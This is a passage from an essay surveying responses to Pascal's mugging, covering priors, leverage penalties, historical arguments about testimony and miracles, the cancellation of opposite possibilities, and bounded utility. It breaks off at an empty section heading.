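The argument that evidence can't persuade a listener who refuses to pay now assumes that evidence changes credences only through Bayes' rule. Revising the prior gives up that premise without refuting the argument. This is reasonable for a human being to do, but Yudkowsky has no rule to replace the premise and calls the idea "formally a tad underspecified". Without a rule, the listener can't say how far to raise the prior, or why to raise it to one in 1,000 instead of one in 10^50.

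### Imaginary results and ideas not yet thought of

The British statistician I. J. Good recommended the method that Yudkowsky's listener rejects, which Good called the device of imaginary results. People often don't know what prior to give a hypothesis, but they may have a clearer idea of what would change their minds. They can imagine an experiment, ask what they would believe afterwards, and apply Bayes' rule backwards to find the prior. For example, someone might say they would be undecided if a supposed telepath called 20 coin tosses correctly in a row. If a real telepath would never miss, this implies a prior for telepathy of about one in a million.

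Good's method can also change a person's judgement about the experiment. If one in a million seems far too generous a prior, the person may decide that 20 correct calls shouldn't be enough after all. The mugger assumes that the listener has to raise the prior, but the listener could equally conclude that even a burning sky shouldn't convince anyone of the number of victims. The method doesn't allow the listener to keep both judgements when they conflict. Imagined evidence is especially useful for finding such conflicts because nobody has to wait for the real evidence to appear, and a person thinking calmly beforehand will probably judge it better than someone who is watching the sky open.

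A listener who wants to be open to surprises and stay coherent could set some credence aside in advance. The American philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony gave part of his credence to a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories proposed so far is true. When somebody thinks of a new theory, the listener can take its prior from this reserve without pretending that the prior was zero before.

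Suppose the listener holds back one part in 1,000 of their probability for theories they haven't thought of. None of their existing theories predicted the burning sky, so when it opens, they can look for new ones and divide the reserve among them. This resembles what Yudkowsky's listener does, and it seems a sensible way to treat the physics of an outer world that nobody has yet described. But the listener had already heard the mugger's claim and given it a probability of one in a googolplex before the sky opened, so it isn't a new idea.

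The listener might point out that some theory not yet thought of could make the mugger's claim much less surprising, but that possibility already affects the claim's probability today. If the claim has even one chance in 10^301 of being true given that all existing theories are wrong, the possibility contributes 10^-304 to the claim's present probability, and the expected number of victims is again practically a googolplex. The listener could decline to say how probable the claim is on theories that nobody has thought of, which has some merit because no one knows what those theories predict. But the claim would then have no definite overall probability, and the listener couldn't use expected value to justify either paying or refusing.

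### When the argument itself may be wrong

People can doubt their calculations without waiting for the sky to open. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving the probability of a disaster really gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

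Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the disaster if the argument is flawed. The total chance of the disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

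A flaw rate of one in 1,000 isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also describe a flaw in the safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven. The analysis relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years. But nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found and fixed the flaw.

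The leverage penalty is itself an argument that could be wrong, and even a tiny chance of that leaves the expected number of victims close to a googolplex. More arguments for refusing would help only if they were independent. Two independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, would both fail one time in a million. It would take about 3.3 × 10^99 such arguments to reduce the chance that they all fail to one in a googolplex.

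Doubting this reasoning doesn't help much either. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90 percent chance that their own method is wrong and that people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10 percent chance that their method is right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million. An error could also mean that the true probability is below the report's figure, but an estimate that low has hardly any room to fall, so doubt can change it noticeably only by raising it.

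Taken without limit, this would make every action terrifying. Nobody can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that since there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks balance. It's less clear that this reply works for the mugger's threat, because the mugger has at least described a way for five dollars to matter.

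Yudkowsky's mugger makes the same point more personally by asking whether the listener could make N statements of any kind and be wrong only about once. The listener admits they couldn't, but says a hypothesis must meet some condition before anyone needs to worry about being overconfident in rejecting it. That seems right, although Yudkowsky doesn't say what the condition is.

### Shrinking large claims towards ordinary ones

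Doubt can also count against paying if the listener applies it to the claimed benefit instead of the probability. Holden Karnofsky makes this case in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. A beer-rating site he describes handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By that formula, the restaurant with 200 reviews would score 4.70 and the one with three would score 3.97.

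Karnofsky treats claims about the effects of an action in the same way. His bell-curve prior for the value of a person's actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever units suit the case. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes' rule weights the prior and the estimate by how precise they are, and the adjusted value is

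X / (1 + s²).

Karnofsky sets s equal to X because the mugger's estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X. The value of paying is then X / (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. The value shrinks as the threat grows, so a threat against a googolplex people deserves practically no attention.

The formula also seems to allow persuasion, because a smaller error makes the estimate count for more. If s were 1, the listener should accept half of what the mugger claims, even half a googolplex. But on a bell curve that narrow, the chance of a false reading of X when the truth is 0 is roughly e^(−X²/2), which for a googolplex is far below one in a googolplex. No human brain is that reliable, because it can hallucinate the evidence, so the formula allows persuasion only if we ignore the evidence limit.

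The bell curve is also the wrong shape for the prior, as Toby Ord argued in the comments on the post. The effects of paying the mugger don't follow a bell curve, though many things roughly do. Paying almost certainly does nothing, and otherwise it affects a googolplex people, with hardly any probability in between. The curve also falls so steeply that it puts the chance of an action lying more than 40 standard deviations above average at less than one in 10^349, and nobody has learned that from everyday choices. A prior with fatter tails would leave more room for huge effects, but it would give much less protection against muggers.

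Karnofsky in turn rejected the adjustment that *Probing the Improbable* proposes. Giving one's method a 90 percent chance of being wrong reduces a benefit only by a factor of ten, while the bell curve can reduce it by any factor. Both sides accept Bayes' rule but disagree about the prior.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tries to do without such a tiny prior. Karnofsky wants to happily pay a dollar for a well-established 10/N chance of saving N lives, but still refuse a dollar to a stranger who promises the same result. Karnofsky proposes combining several ways of judging an action and giving less weight to the less certain ones. One way might be to apply the rule of thumb that giving money to strangers is rarely a good idea. The calculation about the mugger is so uncertain that combining it with this rule barely changes the conclusion.

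This avoids a mistake that Karnofsky describes. Someone is confused about how likely it is that a donation will save 10^50 lives, but feels unable to give a probability below one in a million. They therefore use one in a million, and conclude with great confidence that the donation saves 10^44 lives on average. Karnofsky adds that refusing to bet at a million to one may only show that a person dislikes such bets, not that their credence is at least one in a million.

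But the model doesn't show that a person who maximises expected value can refuse the stranger. If the combined credence in the stranger's promise is higher than 10/N, the promise is worth more on average than the well-established offer, however weak the basis for that credence. Karnofsky's worked example compares medians instead of averages, because distributions with very fat tails have unrealistically high averages. The general points are supposed to hold for averages too, but the mugger exploits those high averages.

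### Pascal plans for his own mistakes

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) asks how much it protects a person to expect to misjudge tiny probabilities. The paper continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal has lost his wallet and tells his friend Arnauld that he looks forward to being mugged again. Arnauld suggests that he choose a plan now, while he can think clearly, and allow for the mistakes he is likely to make in a dark alley.

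In the simplest version there are two equally common types of mugger. One has a probability of 10^-16 of being honest, given how he looks, and the other has a probability of 10^-20. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random, so whatever he guesses, the chance that the mugger is honest is the average of the two, about 5.0005 × 10^-17. The mugger asks for Pascal's estimate, p, and offers 1.5/p happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, so the deal always looks to Pascal like a 50 percent profit.

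| Pascal's guess | Days promised | Value as Pascal sees it in the alley | Value by his earlier plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10^-20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 | About 7,500 |

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse muggers who strike him as relatively honest and pay those who strike him as especially shady. A low guess is more likely to be too low than too high, and the mugger responds to it with a much bigger promise. Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average, which makes every offer worth 1.5 days, so he should accept them all. Arnauld replies that Pascal might also misjudge how far to trust his guesses.

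Russell's more realistic version measures probabilities by their log odds, which for very small probabilities are nearly the same as the exponent when the probability is written as a power of ten. Before meeting a mugger, Pascal expects the right exponent to be about −16, with a standard deviation of 2. His estimate of the exponent in the alley has a random error with a standard deviation of 3. Russell reports that Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, and so turn down a mugger who offers a hundredfold return.

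That figure doesn't follow from the assumptions. Weighting the prior and the estimate by their precision gives a mean exponent of −14.77 with a variance of 36/13. But Pascal needs the average probability, which is much higher than the middle value when the probabilities are widely spread, because the few large ones account for most of the average. The correction adds half the variance times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 3.19, to the exponent, giving −11.58. He should therefore multiply his estimate by 2.6 instead of dividing it by 225. Mistakenly using 13/36, the inverse of the variance, reproduces Russell's figures to within rounding.

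| Pascal's estimate | Adjustment in Russell's paper | Adjustment on a direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | Divide by about 5,000 | Divide by about 9 |
| 10^-12 | Divide by 225 | Multiply by about 2.6 |
| 10^-20 | Multiply by about 1,500 | Multiply by about 900,000 |

Pascal's average probability before he meets anyone is about 4 × 10^-12, and he should scale down only estimates above that. An estimate of 10^-12 falls below it, though it is far above the typical value of 10^-16. To resist a hundredfold return, he would need an estimate above about 10^-8.5, which is higher than he is ever likely to make. After the correction, the advice to favour shady muggers is even more extreme, and Pascal has almost no protection against generous offers.

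In the alley with the burning sky, the number of victims is a googolplex whatever the listener thinks of the mugger. A shadier mugger doesn't make up for his looks with a bigger number, so the more honest-looking one is the better bet. But Russell's adjustment is always finite, and a googolplex divided by 9, or by 5,000, is still far more than enough victims to outweigh five dollars, so a listener who plans in this way will pay both muggers.

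## What the mugger's words and wonders are evidence for

Seeing the sky tear open is good evidence that something very strange is happening, but much weaker evidence about how many people it involves. The listener in *Pascal's Muggle* makes this distinction when they accept that the mugger may be a Matrix Lord but still dismiss the claim about a googolplex lives. Whether they are right to accept one and dismiss the other depends on what else could explain what they saw.

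### Three explanations for a burning sky

The most ordinary explanation is *trickery*, meaning that the mugger has no unusual powers and the listener is deluded, dreaming or watching an illusion. *Modest power* means that the mugger can interfere with our world from outside it but couldn't torture more than a billion people. The *full claim* is that the mugger can torture a googolplex people and will do so unless the listener pays.

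Suppose the listener initially gives modest power a probability of one in 10^12, the full claim one in 10^15, and trickery nearly all the rest. Suppose also that a burning sky is a billion times as probable if the mugger has real powers as it is under trickery. The burning sky is still no more probable under the full claim than under modest power, because setting the sky on fire takes the same ability whether the mugger has a billion prisoners or a googolplex.

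| Evidence so far | Trickery | Modest power | Full claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost certain | One in 10^12 | One in 10^15 |
| The sky burns (a billion to one) | 99.9% | 0.1% | One in a million |
| The planets move and observatories confirm it (another million to one) | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| More wonders, up to the evidence limit of 10^20 | One in 10^8 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The full claim becomes a trillion times as probable, but then stops rising at one in 1,000. Each wonder multiplies the odds of modest power and of the full claim by the same factor, so modest power stays a thousand times as probable as the full claim. Witnesses and instruments help to rule out trickery, but a neighbour or an observatory that observed the sky opening still hasn't observed a googolplex people.

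The prior alone sets the ceiling. With a leverage penalty, the full claim starts out less probable than modest power by a factor of roughly a googolplex, and nothing the mugger does will narrow that gap. A simplicity prior can set the ceiling much higher. A program for an outer world with unlimited memory doesn't have to specify a memory limit, so it may be no longer than a program for a world with room for only a billion victims. If a listener gave modest power and the full claim equal priors, seeing the planets move would persuade them that the mugger has powers and raise the probability of the full claim to nearly 50 percent.

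A credence of one in 1,000 is well short of belief, but by the expected-value calculation the listener would still have to pay.

### Hume, Price and Babbage on testimony

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that testimony establishes a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Likewise, under Bayes' rule, a report makes an event more likely than not only if, beforehand, a true report of it was more probable than a false one. The same applies to the mugger, so a listener who starts by giving the threat a probability of one in a googolplex can't be persuaded by reports if the chance of getting false ones was even one in 10^20.

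Hume treated the uniform experience of humanity as a proof against miracles. The philosopher John Earman attacked this argument in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). According to Millican's *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013), Earman charges that the supposed proof is little more than a dogmatic assumption about uniform experience. The charge would also apply to a listener who says that nobody has ever torn open the sky and so nobody ever will. A long run of uneventful days makes a burning sky improbable, but it can't lower the probability to zero or anywhere near one in a googolplex.

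Richard Price, the Welsh minister who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published, replied to Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767). Price noted that a particular lottery ticket is much less likely to win than a newspaper is to print the wrong number, yet readers believe the newspaper when it announces the winner. He concluded that improbability alone doesn't make testimony unbelievable. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Price also argued that Hume had underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses, and used Bayes's results to show how fallible evidence could add up to establish a very improbable event.

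The lottery argument works because a mistaken report could have taken many other forms, which is also why a written record of coin tosses can overcome odds of a million to one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how much the number of possible mistakes matters, using a witness who is wrong one time in ten. If somebody draws one of the numbers 1 to 1,000 from an urn and the witness says it was 79, the witness has a 90 percent chance of being right, because a mistaken witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers. If the urn instead contains 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness says the white ball came out, every mistake about a black ball would produce that same report. The chance that the ball was white is then 9 in 1,008, or just under 1 percent.

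The mugger's threat is more like the white ball, because frauds and deluded people are especially likely to come up with a story about countless lives. So Price's lottery shows that evidence can sometimes overcome a tiny prior, but not that the mugger's word can.

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed some of the first computers, turned the argument about witnesses into a calculation in the 1830s. He estimated that about 200 billion people had died without coming back to life, and so put the odds against a resurrection at 200 billion to one. He then imagined independent witnesses who are each right 99 times in 100. Six of them would all be wrong only once in a trillion times, which is five times less likely than the resurrection. Bayes' rule gives nearly the same result, with odds of almost five to one in favour of the miracle if all six report it. Babbage concluded that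 enough independent witnesses could outweigh any improbability, however great.

That is true of a googolplex too, although it would take about 5 × 10^99 such witnesses, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The bigger problem is that the witnesses aren't independent. Everybody in the street is looking at the same sky, so a good enough illusion would fool all of them at once. If there is one chance in a million of such an illusion, a crowd of any size can provide a likelihood ratio of at most a million to one. At that limit, the odds against even Babbage's resurrection would still be 200,000 to one. The listener may also be deluded, and a delusion could distort what they hear from every witness.

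Unlike Babbage's witnesses, who could see whether the man was alive, the mugger's witnesses can't see the victims. Even if they were completely independent and never wrong, their testimony would establish only that the wonders happened.

### Evidence for telepathy that supports fraud

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes discussed a similar modern case in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). In the 1940s the British researcher S. G. Soal tested a woman who seemed to be telepathic by having her guess which of five cards another person was looking at. She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 guesses, when luck alone would give about 7,420. Luck would produce a score that high roughly once in 10^138 attempts. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, this result would make telepathy the more probable one for almost any prior, however low.

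Jaynes wasn't convinced, because luck and telepathy weren't the only possibilities. Someone could have cheated or recorded the guesses badly, and either would make a high score just as likely as telepathy would. If deception starts with a credence of one in 1,000 and telepathy with one in a billion, then after the results rule out luck, deception is still a million times as probable as telepathy. A better score should therefore make the sceptic more confident that something went wrong. In 1978 Betty Markwick published strong evidence that Soal had manipulated the data in an earlier series of telepathy tests.

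Hiller and Hasan's Pascal says he would react the same way to tossing fifty heads in a row. He would worry that he was mad, or living in a faulty simulation, before he got excited about his winnings.

Wonders that luck can't explain first support trickery, which people find more plausible than beings from outside our world. If further wonders rule out trickery, most of the credence goes to the mugger having modest power, because that was more probable than the full claim to begin with and explains the wonders just as well. Jaynes thought telepathy could still become believable if experimenters excluded every kind of deception. Similarly, to make the number of victims believable, the mugger would have to produce something that modest power wouldn't.

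### Could anything reveal the number?

Stating the number is little evidence that the threat is real. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* asks why a being who could destroy vast populations with less effort than it takes to earn five dollars wouldn't exaggerate by a factor of ten or a hundred and ask for six dollars or ten. Another answers that a liar wouldn't bother with a factor of ten when they could name any number, and that a being who really had so many victims might as well tell the truth. Both could be right, in which case honest and dishonest muggers would name much the same numbers.

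A feat of computation would be harder to fake. The mugger could solve a puzzle that takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. If the answer is a string of n bits and there is no better method than trying every string, solving the puzzle takes up to 2^n attempts and checking the answer takes one. An answer of 333 bits would show that the mugger could make about a googol attempts, and it would fit on a postcard. An answer showing that the mugger could make a googolplex attempts would be about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, too long for the listener to read. Even the 333-bit answer might prove very little, because a being who runs our world could have read it in the mind of whoever set the puzzle.

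Some feats that sound much greater need hardly any computation. The mugger could correctly announce that 3^^^^3 ends in 387, but a person with a pencil can work this out in minutes by keeping track of only the last few digits.

Cleverer tests exist in theory. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues proved that a checker with limited computing power can verify that a program eventually stops, however long it would run. The checker does this by questioning two computers that have unlimited computing power and share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. The listener has no way to stop a being who runs our world from passing messages between the two computers. Even if the listener could, learning that a program would eventually stop doesn't show that anybody has run it.

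The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* offers more direct evidence, a chance to play with the program that contains the googolplex people. By reading the code, the listener could learn what would happen if a computer ran it to the end. The code might include an instruction to create a person and repeat this a googolplex times. But anyone can write that instruction, and a computer with modest memory would run out of space long before finishing.

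The listener would learn more from meeting the inhabitants. Suppose the program shows them inhabitants one at a time, chosen at random. A listener who looks at n of N inhabitants should expect about n²/(2N) repeats. At one a second, looking at a billion inhabitants would take 32 years. A population of 10^17 would produce about five repeats in that time, so seeing none would suggest that the population is larger.

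This would rule out a being with room for only a billion prisoners. It wouldn't favour a googolplex over a googol, or even over 10^30, since a being with any of these numbers of prisoners would pass the test equally well. The mugger could also cheat by creating each inhabitant only when the listener looks, which would take only a billion people over the listener's 32 years. Asking for particular inhabitants wouldn't help, because writing down the position of a typical person in a list of a googolplex takes about a googol digits.

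The most promising evidence may be the mugger's offer to explain the physics of the higher universe. People often accept numbers too large to count when a well-tested theory implies them. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (Mowshowitz) distinguishes numbers that come from mathematics people can check from numbers that somebody picked when designing a pamphlet. If the laws of the outer world were short, fitted every experiment the listener tried and allowed unlimited computation, then a limit on the mugger's power would be an extra assumption that needed its own support. Evidence for the laws would then make the mugger's full claim more probable relative to the claim that the mugger has only modest power.

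Even so, the laws would show only what is possible in the outer world, not what this mugger is able or intends to do. A listener with a leverage penalty would also reject the laws, just as Yudkowsky's physicist rejected the colleague's equations about dark energy.

A record of kept promises would help in a different way, as evidence that the mugger tells the truth about things the listener can't check. Suppose the mugger has made a thousand promises, from card tricks to moving planets, and kept them all. A mugger who broke one promise in ten at random would have only about one chance in 10^46 of such a record. But a patient swindler would keep every small promise to make the big lie believable. If even one dishonest mugger in a hundred works this way, a perfect record can't multiply the odds of honesty by more than a hundred.

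In the example with the three explanations, a mugger with modest power must be lying about the number. Once trickery is ruled out, multiplying the odds of the full claim by a hundred would raise its probability from one in 1,000 to one in 11. Another hole in the sky would raise it much less. A listener who started with more trust in the number could be convinced this way, but one who started at one in a googolplex would barely change their estimate.

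### Smaller chances for bigger promises

Everything so far assumes that if the mugger has the victims, paying would save them. Several philosophers have argued that the mugger's words give little or no reason to pay, even when the stakes are this high.

*Counting on Numbers* (Baumann 2009), a reply to Bostrom in the same issue of the journal *Analysis*, opens with a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. In the next game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because the second player still wins by naming the higher number. Bostrom's Pascal loses it by naming a probability before the mugger names a reward.

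According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, Baumann's solution is that the probability that the mugger is honest should fall as the promised reward grows. The post rejects this because the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any reward, and a bigger promise doesn't make that magic less likely to exist.

A commenter there defends the falling probability with the example of a card trick. Pascal might put the chance that the mugger has magical powers and would keep any promise at one in 10^30. But if the mugger promised only an easy card trick, Pascal should expect to see it, perhaps with a probability of 0.8, so the probability does depend on the promise. The post's author replies that most of the 0.8 comes from muggers who would use sleight of hand, and that the chance of a card trick performed by real magic is still tiny.

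Baumann is right that for promises ordinary people can keep, such as doing card tricks and repaying money, the probability should fall quickly as the promise grows. Only magic could produce larger rewards, and their probability depends on how much the magic could deliver. Refusing is justified only if that probability keeps falling at least as fast as the promise grows, and Baumann's games give no reason why it should. They do show that Pascal shouldn't commit himself to a probability first.

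Frauds might prefer bigger numbers than truthful muggers do, in which case naming a big number would also count against the mugger. Suppose every fraud threatens a googolplex people, but only one truthful mugger in a trillion does. Hearing that number then divides the odds that the mugger is truthful by a trillion. This is strong evidence against believing the mugger, but it wouldn't change the result of an expected-value calculation about paying, because a googolplex divided by a trillion is still enormous.

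### Why would such a being want a wallet?

The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal’s Mugging* tells Pascal that his word must count at least a little in favour of what he says. Hiller and Hasan disagree, because somebody with such vast powers wouldn't need to bother with Pascal's wallet. By Bayes' rule, the request changes the odds that the mugger has the powers by a factor of

P(asks for the wallet | has powers) / P(asks for the wallet | has no powers).

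If a powerless stranger is more likely to make this request than a powerful being is, then the request is evidence that the mugger has no powers. Suppose one powerless stranger in 10,000 would make it, but only one powerful being in a billion would. The request then makes it 100,000 times less probable that the mugger has powers.

This is a good reason to doubt a mugger who has only talked. It can't justify keeping the five dollars by itself, since a factor of 100,000 is tiny compared with a googolplex, and the evidence of the burning sky would soon outweigh it. But the request for money is still puzzling after the sky opens, because a being who can do such things must want something other than five dollars. Yudkowsky's mugger wants a video to show at a decision theory conference. A listener who doesn't know the real motive can't be sure how the mugger will respond to the money, or whether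 paying makes torture less likely.

### Do the opposite possibilities cancel?

Hiller and Hasan build their main answer on this uncertainty. In their story, a stranger asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal refuses to pay and that one of the mugger's companions then gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. Pascal sees no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. The mugger's trick is to draw attention to one remote possibility so that Pascal overlooks the opposite ones. Once Pascal includes them all, the huge rewards for paying and for refusing are equal, so he can decide based only on the money in his wallet.

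Hiller and Hasan don't think people should ignore all small probabilities. A needless drive has only a slight chance of making the climate worse, but it has an even smaller chance of making things better, so the risk counts. Pascal also has reason to step back from a mugger who might knock him out. The attack could come at any of countless moments, each with a negligible probability, but stepping back makes it less likely at every one. Possibilities cancel only when each has an equally weighty opposite on the other side of the choice.

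In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky replies that nothing requires the chance that paying helps to equal the chance that it harms. Even if the two were equal before the mugger spoke, they would stay equal only if the mugger's exact words were equally probable in both cases. If the chance that paying prevents the torture is one in 10^20, and the chance that paying causes it is smaller by one part in a trillion, the difference is one in 10^32, and paying still saves 10^(10^100 − 32) people on average. The five dollars would matter only if the two chances agreed to about a googol decimal places.

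The best defence of cancellation is that exact equality isn't always a coincidence. Someone who knows nothing about a die except that it has six faces gives each face a probability of exactly one sixth, because they have no reason to favour any of them. Perhaps the listener is equally ignorant about what beings outside our world want. If so, they can conclude that the two tiny chances are equal without measuring them, because they have no evidence either way.

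This defence is plausible for an arbitrary act, such as typing a random string of letters, but the mugger has supplied some evidence. One commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* points out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another objects that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so facts about people may not apply. But if there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that they do, the two sides are no longer exactly equal.

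Adding more beings with demands of their own doesn't help either. Another commenter compares the many gods of Pascal's wager to gaming tables in a crowded room. If picking the number 1 at one table wins a lottery ticket, the other tables don't make picking 1 any less sensible, unless doing so makes the player lose equally good tickets elsewhere.

Yudkowsky is right about the arithmetic. A listener who has exact credences and counts every victim equally can't rely on the opposing possibilities to cancel out, and Hiller and Hasan's stranger admits that Pascal should perhaps accept the offer if the totals aren't equal. But this doesn't show that the listener should pay. When a commenter suggested that Yudkowsky might have the sign wrong, he replied, "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." If paying were more likely to cause the torture than to prevent it, by one part in a trillion,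 the listener would have to keep the five dollars for the sake of a googolplex people. A rumour about the mugger's character could then reverse the decision.

A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* thinks this makes the mugger almost unnecessary. If the mugger can exploit you, the commenter argues, you have "already been mugged by your own decision theory", since the next rock you see could be a superintelligent alien with demands of its own.

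If exact cancellation did hold before any evidence came in, people could do what most of them want, which is to refuse a bare threat but pay a mugger who had opened the sky and kept a thousand promises. After that evidence, the two possibilities would no longer look equally likely. This position would be coherent, because for every demonstration that paying would help, the listener could imagine an equally likely one that it would harm, and today's credences would average over both. But the average credence that paying helps and the average credence that it harms would also have to match to a googol decimal places.

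### A policy of ignoring threats

Someone could also believe every word the mugger says and still refuse. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* claims that the torture version stops being a problem for anyone who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides.

A mugger makes a threat because the listener might pay. If the mugger knows that the listener never pays, neither making the threat nor carrying it out earns anything, so there is no reason to make it. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* adds that giving in would encourage people to use such threats to manipulate the listener, and could interfere with the response to a real threat.

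The policy protects only against muggers who know about it and want the money. It wouldn't deter a mugger who is making a video for a conference, since a refusal might improve the video. A listener who counts every victim equally can't dismiss a tiny chance of meeting such a mugger, unless Mowshowitz is right that giving in would do harm on the same scale.

A policy of refusing threats to deter them doesn't help in the version with a reward, because that version has no threat. The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal’s Mugging* offers happy days and calls the deal foreign trade that will boost the economy of the Seventh Dimension. Both sides gain if he is honest, so somebody who accepts every mutually beneficial trade should agree.

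A mugger who knows about the policy can instead say that somebody else is about to torture a googolplex people, and that five dollars will pay for their rescue. The listener could refuse this too, because anyone could make the same offer to get money. But that is an argument about fraud, and it again has to outweigh the small chance that the offer is real.

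## Refusing to pay whatever the probability

A listener who maximises expected value can't both keep their money today and stay open to persuasion. Several philosophers would keep the listener's credence the same and change the rule for acting on it.

### A cap on badness

Suppose nothing can be worse than losing V dollars. Then, however many victims the mugger names, the expected cost of refusing is at most V times the listener's credence in the threat, and the listener should pay only if that product exceeds five dollars. The cap also keeps expected values finite, since de Blanc's theorem applies only to unbounded utilities.

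The cap can come on gradually. Let the badness of torturing n people be

10^19 × n / (n + 10^12) dollars.

One victim then counts as ten million dollars, a trillion victims count as half the maximum, and a googolplex victims count as almost all of it. Suppose the listener starts with a credence of one in 10^20.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Credence in the claim | Expected cost of refusing | Choice |
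|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | One in 10^20 | 10 cents | Refuse |
| 50 to 1 | One in 2 × 10^18 | 5 dollars | Either |
| A billion to 1 | One in 10^11 | 100 million dollars | Pay |
| 10^20 to 1 | One half | 5 × 10^18 dollars | Pay |

The cap lets this listener refuse the bare threat, which they would otherwise have had to pay, and still reach even odds that it is true if the best possible evidence arrives. But a cap much higher than this would bring the dilemma back. The listener needs a credence of at least one in 10^20 to be open to persuasion and below 5/V to refuse, so V must be less than 5 × 10^20 dollars, a loss as bad as the torture of fifty trillion people.

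A listener who caps how bad any outcome can be also pays long before believing the claim. In the table, paying becomes the better choice while the claim still has less than one chance in 10^18 of being true. To refuse until the odds were even, the listener would have to count nothing as worse than losing ten dollars.

An ugly consequence of the formula is that if the mugger is already torturing a quadrillion people, one more victim adds about ten dollars to the total, although that person suffers exactly as much as the first. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical of a limit on badness because further years of bad life don't seem to get any less bad. A limit on the goodness of one person's extra years is easier to accept, and they cite Bernard Williams for a classic defence of it. So a cap is a better answer to Bostrom's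 mugger, who offers happy days to Pascal himself, than to a mugger who threatens other people.

A capped listener will also take terrible gambles. Suppose they must choose between the certain torture of 10^15 people and a 99 percent chance that the mugger tortures 10^30. By the formula, the certain torture is 99.9 percent as bad as anything could be, and the gamble's expected badness is 99 percent of the maximum, so the listener should choose the gamble.

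Suffering that the listener can't affect also changes how much other suffering counts. If a quadrillion people are in agony in a distant galaxy, the torture of the listener's neighbour counts as much as losing ten dollars instead of ten million. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about good outcomes, arguing that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty can't be trivial just because things went wonderfully in remote galaxies long ago.

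Some people cap utility because unbounded utilities lead to infinite expectations that they can't compare. *Evaluating the Infinite* calls this premature. A cap changes how people should choose even when everything is finite, for example by ruling out the view that an extra happy life is worth the same however many others there are. If hyperreal numbers can rank infinite expectations, this reason for a cap is much weaker. Wanting to refuse muggers is a separate reason for a cap, and the hyperreals don't affect it.

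### A googolplex victims, not all different

The limited variety of human lives might also set a cap. If a human brain passed through a thousand of its possible states every second for a century, at most about 10^(10^28) different lives would be possible. So among a googolplex victims with lifespans no longer than ours, nearly everyone would have exact duplicates.

Whether that matters morally is disputed. Wilkinson holds, in *In defence of fanaticism*, that each additional identical life is worth the same, however many already exist. Suppose the mugger tortures two people with identical minds in identical rooms. If duplicates don't count, freeing one of them achieves nothing, because the same experience goes on next door. Worse, in a large enough universe every possible human experience is already happening somewhere, so even the torture of the mugger's first victim wouldn't count.

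The case for ignoring duplicates is stronger when the victims are simulations. If an engineer doubled every wire in a computer simulating one victim, so that two wires carried each signal, this arguably would not create a second sufferer. It is hard to say how far apart the two sets of wires would have to be before there were two sufferers.

Even if each different life counts only once, up to 10^(10^28) lives are at stake, so a listener who starts with a probability of one in 10^20 would still have far more than enough reason to pay the five dollars.

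### Rounding down to zero

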